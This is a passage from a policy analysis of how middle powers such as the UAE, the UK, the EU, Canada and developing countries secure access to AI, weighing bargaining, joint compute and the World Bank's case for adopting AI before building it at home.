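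The agreement reserves the campus's compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The campus's first big component is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The computers are in the emirate, but their operators are subject to American courts. People who equate sovereignty with legal control object to this kind of arrangement. The same objection applies to Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, which the emirate's government agreed in 2025 to build with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company.

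G42's 2024 partnership with Microsoft separates ownership from control in a similar way. G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft operates it, provides the cloud services and is responsible for compliance under an agreement between the two governments. Tanner and colleagues judge that this lets the UAE expand its computing power quickly but hands many decisions about security and governance to an American company. They see the country as an infrastructure hub rather than a full AI producer, although it has also developed its own Falcon and Jais models.

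American export licences give Washington further control. As part of the 2025 deal, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements, enough for only a small part of the planned campus. Because each licence covers a limited quantity, the United States can review the UAE's conduct each time it asks for more. Song and colleagues report that the UAE also accepted limits on collaboration with China.

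Chatham House calls the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal, and the country has won more than most. Its financial ties with the laboratories are also growing. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Such investments give OpenAI a reason to oppose a cut-off, but they do not give the UAE a vote on American export policy.

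Hosting the campus also creates risks and costs. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. The site is beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States stations aircraft. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was redesigning the project as a network of smaller sites, some underground, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or what it would cost. Work continued at the original location. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the developers completed the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, in December. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) notes that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current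 demand.

The UAE has also begun to supply compute to others. The supercomputer it is funding for India can perform eight billion billion calculations per second (8 exaflops). The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi is also a partner. Joshi sees the deal as evidence that middle powers can avoid simple dependence on the United States or China. The deal gives the UAE influence in India and India a second partner. But the chips are American, so both countries still depend on Washington to allow their export.

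Saudi Arabia is attempting something similar through Humain, an AI company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. The US Commerce Department gave Humain the same chip allowance as G42 in November 2025. In September 2026, Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors and build more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* in the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026). Humain says construction is on schedule despite the war.

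### The United Kingdom: three kinds of compute

The UK has expensive electricity and less capital to offer, but it has strong universities and AI companies. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 divided the compute the country needs into three tiers. The public sector owns or directs "sovereign" compute, so ministers can assign it to research or an emergency. "Domestic" compute is in the UK but in private hands. "International" compute is abroad, and the UK gets access to it through agreements with friendly countries.

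The division helps governments avoid overspending. A government may need to control the machines that run an essential public service, but it has little reason to own those that help an online shop write product descriptions. Even the sovereign tier depends on foreign suppliers, though. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, runs on Nvidia chips.

The government has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to strengthen British capabilities for growth and national security. This is far too little to compete at the frontier, but it could help the country develop and keep a few specialities, which Chatham House thinks Britain failed to do with DeepMind.

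Britain relies on its relations with American companies for access to frontier models. It signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both cover the use of AI in public services, and OpenAI's also covers possible investment in infrastructure. The memorandums make cooperation easier, but they are not legally binding and do not provide the guaranteed long-term access that Chatham House recommends. Neither company could promise to ignore an order from the American government.

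Agreements between governments can be fragile too. In September 2025, the United States and the UK signed a Technology Prosperity Deal that included cooperation on AI. Three months later, the United States suspended work on it because of disagreements over trade. The suspension did not cut off British access to AI models, but it showed that an unrelated dispute can disrupt even a close ally's technology agreements.

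The UK's best bargaining asset may be its AI Security Institute, whose researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Developers benefit from this expertise, so they have a reason to give the institute early access. But the United States could train more of its own testers, and losing British help would inconvenience American laboratories without stopping their work.

### When does a chokepoint give a country bargaining power?

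Supporters of leverage often point to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Without these machines, TSMC could not make Nvidia's best GPUs. In theory, this gives the Netherlands one of the strongest positions of any middle power.

The Dutch government has used this position mainly against China and at the urging of the United States. It has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 and later restricted some older ones. These controls helped the United States against a rival but did not obviously win the Netherlands better access to AI. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so Washington could also apply its own export rules to them. The Dutch government would therefore find it difficult to let ASML sell against American wishes.

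Using the chokepoint against the United States would be harder still. If the Netherlands stopped exporting new machines, those already in Taiwan would keep working, at least until they needed parts or repairs. The effect on AI would take months or years to appear, whereas an American company can block foreign users of its model within hours. The Netherlands would also hurt ASML, its largest technology company, as well as Taiwan and other partners. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that restricting ASML's exports might go against Dutch and European interests but could still tempt the Dutch and other Europeans if they were desperate. The chokepoint is therefore more useful as a deterrent than for routine use.

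South Korea's position in memory chips is similar. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that supply data to a GPU fast enough to keep it busy. A serious interruption to that supply would quickly limit production of AI hardware. SK Hynix plans to spend about $12.9 billion on a new plant in South Korea for advanced chip packaging, which should strengthen the country's role in the supply chain.

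However, the companies and the government want different things. The firms profit from selling as much memory as possible, and a ban would damage one of South Korea's most important exports. Both companies have factories in China that need American permission to receive equipment. The United States has its own producer, Micron, which could not replace the Korean firms soon but would have a strong incentive to expand.

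*The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The Dutch case suggests this is overstated, because a government with export controls can forbid a profitable sale. But it usually cannot order a company to invest at home, sell at a loss or remain indispensable.

China's controls on rare earths are an example of an effective chokepoint. In 2024 China mined about 60% of the world's rare earths, and it has close to a monopoly on processing them. When it restricted exports during its trade dispute with the United States, the effects were abrupt, and Tanner and colleagues judge that the leverage succeeded. China met three conditions: the state controlled the export licences, buyers could not find substitutes quickly, and the country could withstand retaliation, which few middle powers can do.

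Success also encourages customers to find other suppliers. The United States has since signed minerals agreements with several countries. It has also induced TSMC to build a chip factory in Arizona, which slowly reduces American dependence on production in Taiwan. A chokepoint therefore loses value if its owner threatens to use it too often, and sometimes even if the owner makes few or no threats.

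Some Europeans think the whole strategy is mistaken. Leicht has suggested that Europe could combine its industrial data and engineering skills with American frontier models. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would tie European industry to American laboratories and make it easier to exploit. She also rejects the claim that Europe's economy cannot succeed without frontier models.

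How much leverage a country gains from these arrangements depends largely on their terms. A factory has little left to bargain with after handing over its data in a single transfer, but if it keeps the data and can switch to another model, its American AI supplier has a continuing reason to treat it well. A country that hosts data centres gains leverage if the supplier would struggle to move or replace the computing capacity, but loses that leverage if it has promised cheap power for decades without a guarantee of access in return.

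### The supplier's terms: the American AI Exports Program

The United States wants foreign customers to choose its technology over China's. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects the packages, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Participants must still comply with export controls.

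For a middle power, such a package could be the quickest way to obtain a working AI system. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, has explained the packages as a response to China's success in exporting ready-made telecommunications networks. But few countries need every layer of the AI stack, and many could not put them all to use. The packages also conflict with much of the advice on managed interdependence, because a country that buys every layer from one group of suppliers will find it difficult to replace any of them. Tanner and colleagues warn that foreign governments may see the "full American AI stack" as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and recommend selling separate parts adapted to local needs.

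American strategists have reasons to offer middle powers generous access to AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership provides a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* argues that countries that do not build frontier models still matter greatly, because they will determine much of AI's effect on people's lives. China already offers these countries an alternative. From August 2024 to August 2025, its open models made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, against 15.8% for American ones.

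This competition gives middle powers some bargaining power even if they own no chokepoint. The United States has to offer better terms when a customer could plausibly choose China. But it may also require the customer to give up that option, as it did with the UAE. A government that accepts gets better technology sooner, but it can no longer threaten to buy elsewhere once it signs, so it should try to obtain guarantees of access before then.

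## The case for pooling resources among middle powers

Middle powers could also pay for AI together. None of them can fund a frontier effort alone for long, but several might be able to share compute, models or purchasing. The European Union (EU) has the largest programme of this kind. Canada and Germany have formed an alliance with far less funding, and researchers across Latin America have built a language model together.

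### The argument from scale

Five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Next to that, separate national projects worth a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change the strategic balance.

Countries save the most money by sharing models. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do, and each partner can keep a full copy. Sharing compute saves less, because an hour of GPU time that Poland uses is not available to Portugal. Countries that pool compute can still buy in bulk, keep the machines busier and occasionally combine their hours for a job that none could run alone.

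Countries can also pool different strengths. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) scores seven large economies on what they produce and how well they can govern technology. The EU and India score well on governance but poorly on production, while Taiwan, which makes chips, is among the weakest on governance. The paper proposes that such economies specialise and share the results under common rules.

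García-Herrero and Dutta argue that even a modest shared pool of compute would make dependence reversible, though they accept that a group of dependent countries is still dependent. If a foreign supplier withdrew, members could move their most critical systems to the pool and negotiate from that position. They call specialising together the only response available to countries other than the United States and China. This overlooks the bargaining that the UAE and others already do on their own.

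The best-known political advocate of pooling is Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he argued that a middle power negotiates from a weak position when it deals with a great power alone, and that investing in resilience together is cheaper than each country protecting itself separately. He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the largest cloud companies. He prefers forming different coalitions for different problems rather than one permanent bloc.

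Digital Journal's *Canada's Carney seeks closer Europe ties to counter hostile U.S* (2026) reports that Carney toured Europe that September to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States. His case covers trade and defence as well as AI, and it does not specify what a coalition would buy.

### Brookings's proposal: modular sovereignty

Brookings makes a more detailed proposal, which it calls modular sovereignty. Member countries would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, compute, testing and some datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications, language work and deployment. They would still use American suppliers, as well as Chinese open-weight models where these are cheap and safe to adapt.

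The proposal focuses on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less established than in chatbots and office software. China is already strong in this area and accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to avoid competing on price and to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems whose owners care who controls the technology.

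A first joint project could build on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robotics. Japan would contribute machinery and factory data, South Korea would supply memory chips and its own models, and Europe would provide money and large industrial customers. Companies could keep sensitive data on their own premises through federated training, in which each site trains a copy of the model and shares only the updates. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs, so the project would still depend on American chips.

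The most original part of the plan is joint procurement. Participating governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories, such as telecommunications or robotics, for a set number of years. They would also open these contracts to one another's companies. A supplier with guaranteed orders can borrow against them, and early customers provide the operating data it needs to improve the product.

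EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building works a year. Redirecting 1% of that would be worth €20 billion a year, twice the maximum public funding for the EU's planned AI gigafactories over several years. But most of the €2 trillion pays for things AI companies don't sell. A binding commitment could also require a hospital to buy a worse or more expensive system, which is a loss even if it is never recorded as a subsidy.

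International procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings wants governments to use the security exceptions in those rules. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add criteria other than price to public purchasing, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many decisions. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes can plausibly supply only tens of billions.

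### How the EU pools compute

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). The EU pays part of the cost of each machine, the host country or a group of countries pays the rest, and the partners divide the computing time. For example, the EU paid about half of the roughly €200 million cost of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, and a Finnish-led group of countries paid the rest.

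EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It also oversees 19 "AI factories", support centres attached to the supercomputers where researchers and start-ups can get computing time and free technical help. Another 13 "antennas" extend access to more regions. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, the Commission describes all 19 factories as deployed, but EuroHPC says it is still overseeing their implementation.

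The EU wants up to seven AI gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). One of the smaller sites would have more than seven times as many chips as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier programme. The announced investment is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public.

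#### Who pays

Private consortia will have to raise the money for the EU's AI gigafactories and build them. The EU and the host country promise in advance to buy computing time, and pay for it once the machines are running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) says that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that participating countries must at least match that contribution. If they match it exactly, public buyers will cover at most about a third of the equipment cost.

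This protects taxpayers from paying for a data centre that never opens. It also requires a consortium to finance a site costing at least €4 billion to €5 billion before it receives most of its income. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and member states are to match it. A further €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed.

#### Who gets access

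The gigafactories will be open to public and private users in the participating countries, with a focus on start-ups and smaller companies. Each government decides how to use the computing time it has bought, according to EuroHPC JU. The consortium can sell the rest to customers anywhere in the world.

Under the tender rules, large foreign cloud companies, which may include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can serve as "anchor customers", whose big early contracts make a site commercially viable. The services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Bidders that depend on a few large customers have to explain how they will find more European ones over time. Open Future sees a contradiction in relying on companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce.

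The German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud company has a dominant position. Such a rule would keep ownership European, but it would not fix the shortage of European customers.

#### What exists so far

No gigafactory is operating yet. An informal call for interest drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026). The formal tender opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is only weak evidence of low demand, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

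In November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for the medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states need the extra time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The deadline for the three largest sites stayed at 3 December. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites open within 18 months, so Europe is unlikely to have a working gigafactory before mid-2028.

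### Canada's compute strategy and its alliance with Germany

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI compute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides this into up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, and up to C$300 million to help Canadian companies buy computing time. The supercomputing funds include C$200 million to expand existing facilities while researchers wait for new ones.

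The main new supercomputer will be Canadian-owned and located in Canada. In April 2026, the government opened applications to build it, with up to C$890 million available over seven years, according to Mondaq. Companies can take part only as partners in a consortium. The government also plans to add C$700 million to the fund that helps companies buy compute, The Logic reported.

All of this is national spending. Canada's main attempt to pool resources with another country is its partnership with Germany. In February 2026 the two countries signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, promising to cooperate on secure compute, research, commercialisation and training. However, the Government of Canada's announcement, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), includes no joint budget, shared facility or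 delivery date.

The alliance may grow. Finland agreed in April to explore joining it, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited Berlin in November for further talks. So far, the most concrete link between the Canadian and German AI industries is a private deal. In September, the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). This is more concrete than a declaration of intent because a merged company can combine engineers and customers.

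### Latam-GPT: a shared regional model

Latam-GPT is a much cheaper form of pooling. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project with dozens of institutions across Latin America and presented a first version in February 2026. The partners mainly pool data. Universities, libraries and public bodies contribute texts about the region's history, law and culture, which are scarce in the training data of American models.

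CENIA adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 instead of training a model from scratch, and used Amazon's cloud for the first version. Press reports put the initial budget at about $550,000, mostly from CENIA and the regional development bank CAF. This shows that countries can share a model without first agreeing on who will host an expensive data centre. But the model depends on an American base model and, initially, an American cloud, so this approach does little for countries worried about losing access to future models or computing power.

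### What would a coalition's money buy?

A rough calculation shows what pooled budgets could buy. Developers rarely publish the cost of a frontier training run, but Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. OpenAI's 2025 Stargate plan envisaged spending $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The table therefore uses round assumptions of $1 billion per training run and $50 billion per gigawatt, and converts the budgets to US dollars.

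| Budget | Amount | Training runs at $1 billion | Share of a 1-gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's original compute strategy, five years | $1.4 billion | 1.4 | 3% |
| EU gigafactories, firm EU money plus equal national money | $2.3 billion | 2.3 | 5% |
| EU gigafactories, maximum public money | $11.7 billion | 12 | 23% |
| EU gigafactories, public and private money | $35 billion | 35 | 70% |

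Canada could in theory pay for one frontier training run on rented machines, but this would use up most of a five-year budget on a model that might be outdated within months. Developers also have to pay for staff, many experiments before the run, and serving the finished model. The case for pooling is therefore stronger for the infrastructure and repeated spending needed to stay near the frontier than for a single model.

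Even the full €30 billion would not pay for one 1-gigawatt data centre at this price, and the EU intends to divide it among seven sites. A gigafactory could still train a very large model. If each of 100,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 400 times the estimated training compute of South Korea's A.X K1 and similar to the largest known runs of 2025. But the calculation assumes that one project gets the entire site for three months. Public buyers will control at most about a third of the capacity, and they will have to agree to combine their hours. The frontier will probably have moved well beyond this level by 2028.

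### Obstacles and replies

Every government wants the data centre on its own territory. Germany has raised its gigafactory funding to €1 billion, an increase of about €200 million, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). Under EuroHPC's rules, a country has to pay only for a site within its borders and owes nothing if no consortium wins there, so the national half of the public money is hardly pooled. Without this rule, however, some governments might refuse to contribute.

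Spreading a gigafactory across several countries is one way to settle the argument over its location. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Nokia, Telia and three other companies to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This would work well for thousands of separate jobs, but less well for one huge training run, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly.

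A coalition also needs to decide who controls the machines in a crisis. Contracts can guarantee each member a share of the computing time, but the host country controls the building and its electricity. In March 2020, Germany and France restricted exports of medical equipment even to other EU members. Brookings suggests tying each member's access to its contribution and designing the system so that no member controls all of it. Spreading the machines across several countries would help, though this makes large training runs harder.

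Competition between national companies is another difficulty. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) reported that Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German supermarket group, were among the companies competing for gigafactories when the call opened. Competition can improve the bids, but governments may favour their own companies over the best joint project. Brookings proposes delegating technical decisions to specialists and requiring a supermajority for large allocations, so that no country could block a decision alone.

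Joint decisions also take time. The EU announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025, and the sites will probably open more than three years later. South Korea's model competition took about seven months from its launch to the first evaluation, though part of the difference is that training a model is quicker than building a data centre. To reduce delays, Brookings proposes starting with a few willing governments and admitting others later, which would avoid some vetoes but reduce the initial budget.

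The United States might also retaliate. In September 2026, after the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed closer ties with Canada, President Trump threatened "very serious tariffs", according to Digital Journal's *Canada alliance plan 'not against anyone', EU says after Trump threat* (2026). The dispute was not specifically about AI, but Washington could also tighten licences for the Nvidia chips that a coalition would need. Brookings recommends keeping spare chips, using portable software and presenting joint projects as a way to strengthen supply chains.

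Europe has tried pooling in computing before. Germany and France launched Gaia-X around 2020 to create a federated European system for cloud services and data. The project produced standards and pilot schemes, but no European competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings blames its structure, because Gaia-X had little capital, diffuse leadership and no product that any single organisation was responsible for. The Canada–Germany alliance currently has similar weaknesses. The gigafactories are better designed in this respect, since each consortium has to deliver a particular facility and public buyers commit to using it.

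Brookings's model for success is Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which had its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and binding orders from airlines. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed under a treaty, also had a defined product and generous public funding, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it for regular service. Guaranteed public orders can keep a joint AI project going long enough to find other customers, but those customers will still compare its products with American and Chinese ones.

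## The case for putting adoption before domestic building

Building models, bargaining for access and pooling resources are all ways to secure a supply of AI. Some economists think the more pressing problem for most countries is that their firms, schools and ministries cannot yet make good use of the AI already on sale. On this view, a government should first pay for what people need in order to use AI, such as electricity, internet access, skills and working public services, and build its own models later, if at all.

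The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), on AI in low- and middle-income countries, makes this case most fully. At its launch in August, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

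### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank distinguishes three ways to benefit from AI, each more expensive than the one before:

| Step | Meaning | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Use existing tools as they are | A shopkeeper asks a chatbot for marketing advice | Electricity, a phone or internet connection, basic education |
| Adapt | Adjust models or applications to local languages, laws and conditions | Latam-GPT | Also local data, some computing power and people with AI skills |
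| Advance | Build frontier models and their infrastructure | The leading American and Chinese models | Also advanced chips, large data centres, huge datasets and world-class researchers |

Nearly every country should adopt and adapt existing AI, but only a few have the resources to advance the technology. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), adopting and adapting first helps countries avoid costly attempts to replicate advanced AI before they have the foundations for it.

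The argument is partly historical. The countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers did not always invent them, but they had the infrastructure and skills to use them and reorganised their work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the layout.

The World Bank expects the largest gains to come from adapting imported AI systems, because they often fail in new surroundings. One tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Another, which screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Developers can often fix such problems by training the existing model further on local examples.

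The "advance" category is less clear. The World Bank uses it for frontier models, but its examples include India's Sarvam, the UAE's Falcon and InkubaLM, a small model for African languages. All three were trained from scratch, but none is a frontier model. The cost of competing with OpenAI is therefore not a good reason to reject training a small model from scratch.

### What else the money could buy

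The World Bank reports that in 2024 about a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and about two-thirds had no consistent internet access. Eighty-nine percent of the region's ten-year-olds could not read a simple text. A government in this position could probably do more for AI by connecting schools than by buying GPUs. Small repairs can matter too. In Mali, making community health workers' mobile app more reliable more than doubled their chance of completing the expected number of home visits.

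Some AI tools are also very cheap. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. India set aside roughly $550 million of its AI mission's budget for computing power, enough to pay for 110 million pupils at the Ghanaian price.

Such comparisons hold only if a successful trial works as well on a national scale. That is far from certain, so governments can waste money on adoption as well as on data centres. A review for the World Bank started with 9,762 studies of AI in digital health and found only 17 that gave causal evidence of how a tool for front-line health workers in a poor setting affected health, quality of care or efficiency. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses helped only those that were already doing well.

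### The World Bank's objections to sovereignty measures

The World Bank uses "sovereignty measures" to mean developing local models and chips, subsidising domestic computing infrastructure, and requiring companies to keep data in the country. It accepts that these measures are rational for a government that wants to reduce its dependence, but it doubts that they do so and thinks they cost more than they appear to.

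A country can build its own data centre and still need foreign chips and software to run it. If an American cloud company operates the site, the data may also remain subject to the CLOUD Act. A new domestic chipmaker has to compete with established companies that spread their costs over far more chips. These are strong objections to promises of self-sufficiency, but they matter less to a government that only wants its hospitals' systems to keep running if a foreign provider withdraws, since foreign-made machines it already owns would still work.

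Building at home also ties a government to projects that residents may oppose. A government that has presented a data centre as a matter of national sovereignty cannot move it to another country, as a company could, so it has to face the public anger and bear the cost of any delay. This is the weakest of the World Bank's objections, because data centres attract opposition whatever their purpose, as the bank acknowledges, and because the problem hardly arises when a government rents computing time in existing centres.

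The remaining objection is that when many countries build separate AI stacks, costs rise for all of them.

### The "fragmentation doom loop"

The World Bank takes this idea from Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), which models how countries defend themselves against a dominant power. Its main example is financial services, such as international payments. The process works as follows:

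1. A service becomes more useful as more countries join it, so most of them use the same one, which a dominant country controls.
2. The alternatives stay small and inferior. The dominant country can therefore threaten to cut off access and demand concessions in return for continuing it.
3. Other governments expect this, so they subsidise a domestic alternative and restrict the use of the foreign service.
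4. Each departure makes the shared service less useful for the countries that remain. The departing government ignores this loss because others bear it.
5. The remaining countries now have less reason to stay, so more of them leave.

In the basic version of the model, financial firms in each country combine the shared service with a domestic one:

output = (A × shared^σ + B × domestic^σ)^(β/σ)

"Shared" and "domestic" are the amounts of each service the country uses, σ reflects how easily one can replace the other, and β determines how quickly returns diminish. A and B, the productivity of the shared and domestic services, are the important terms. B depends only on the country's own use of its domestic service, while A is an average based on use in every country. If twenty countries use the shared service equally and one leaves, A falls by a twentieth for the other nineteen, even before any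 of them cuts back.

In this model, every country ends up relying entirely on its domestic service. All are worse off than if the dominant country could not coerce anyone and nobody needed defences. The dominant country loses too, so it can gain by credibly promising to limit its threats. The United States could therefore discourage sovereign AI by making its promises of access harder to break.

The World Bank applies the same reasoning to AI, where scale reduces the cost of making chips, training models and building applications. Small developing countries suffer most from fragmentation because they cannot recreate that scale at home. Established American and Chinese companies can sell parts of the AI stack to everyone.

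The analogy fits some layers better than others. A payment network becomes less useful when members leave, but an open-weight model works just as well in Chile even if South Korea trains its own. South Korea may waste money by duplicating the model, but it bears most of that loss itself. Separate national chip industries would raise costs for other countries, because chip factories need large volumes. However, most sovereign programmes buy the same Nvidia chips as everyone else, which adds to Nvidia's scale. The doom loop is therefore a good argument against dozens of complete national stacks, which few governments are trying to build, but a weaker one against national models.

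### Harm to trading partners

*The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) argues that national programmes can also harm other countries directly. The economist Joan Robinson used "beggar-thy-neighbour" in 1937 for policies that benefit one country while harming others, such as tariffs during the Great Depression. Aaronson sees similar effects when governments reserve subsidised computing power for domestic firms, restrict data flows or withhold advanced chips from competitors.

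Developing countries are in a particularly difficult position because they need AI to keep their exports competitive, but have to buy it from countries that heavily subsidise their own AI industries. Aaronson reports that the EU's AI factories serve only European organisations. A Ghanaian start-up may have to compete with European ones that get free or subsidised computing time there.

The argument applies more to great powers than to middle powers. Aaronson calls the cases selective and notes that most countries have not adopted such policies. The most extreme example is the American attempt to deny China chips, data and capital. A public model for Thai or Swahili does little harm to anyone abroad. Governments can also avoid some harm by letting foreign firms take part, as Japan does in its data-sharing programme.

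### Does the argument apply to rich countries?

South Korea and the United Kingdom already have reliable electricity, widespread internet access and good schools, so their spending on GPUs competes less with basic infrastructure than with retraining, modern hospital systems or help for small firms. The World Bank's warnings about continuing dependence and duplicated stacks apply to them at least as much as to poor countries, since only rich countries could seriously attempt a full stack.

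The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) makes the case for adoption in these richer countries. It argues that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI but could lead in adapting it to their governments and economies, because they have functioning institutions to transform. The paper leaves some hard questions open, including how to guarantee lasting access to foreign models.

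India is somewhere in between. Its AI mission costs less than a dollar per inhabitant over five years, so cancelling it would free little money for the power grid or schools. But that money could buy many cheap AI tools, so adoption is a more realistic alternative use for it than infrastructure. In a country with very few AI engineers, their time may be a greater constraint than the budget.

### How much domestic capacity does adoption need?

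A government that only buys AI still needs staff who can understand how people will use a system, judge vendors' claims and connect public records to the system safely. The World Bank considers these skills more important for governments than the ability to train models. If people who have trained a model are better at judging one, as supporters of domestic building can argue, a ministry could hire a few of them without funding a national model.

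Adoption needs little domestic computing power. A farmer can call a service that uses a model hosted abroad, and some small models work offline on a phone. Adaptation needs more. The World Bank advises developing countries to rent cloud services for their immediate needs, larger middle-income countries to attract private data centres, and smaller neighbours to consider jointly financing regional ones. It cites India's subsidised computing time as a good example, and wants governments to buy local AI products where these work better.

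CNAS could count some of these measures as sovereign AI. The World Bank and the more moderate builders would both subsidise computing time, collect data in local languages and adapt open models. They disagree mainly about whether countries should develop their own chips, train expensive models from scratch and aim for self-sufficiency. The World Bank's recommended "middle path" is close to managed interdependence, in which countries use several suppliers in each layer, keep systems compatible and bargain in groups.

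### Bargaining power and income

A country that only buys AI may have little bargaining power. The World Bank itself doubts that minerals or data will give developing countries much leverage. Few of them can process the minerals, and their data is often scattered across government agencies and many small language communities.

Clayton and colleagues give this reply some support. In their model, a dominant country's power depends on how much worse off its customers would be without it, and rises steeply as its share of supply approaches 100%. Reducing that share from 95% to 85% triples the share a customer country gets from other suppliers, from 5% to 15%, and makes that country much harder to coerce. This is a reason to maintain an alternative, but another foreign supplier or an open-weight model might be enough, without building one at home. But the World Bank reports that the share of notable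 new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020, so the open models available today may become outdated with no free replacement.

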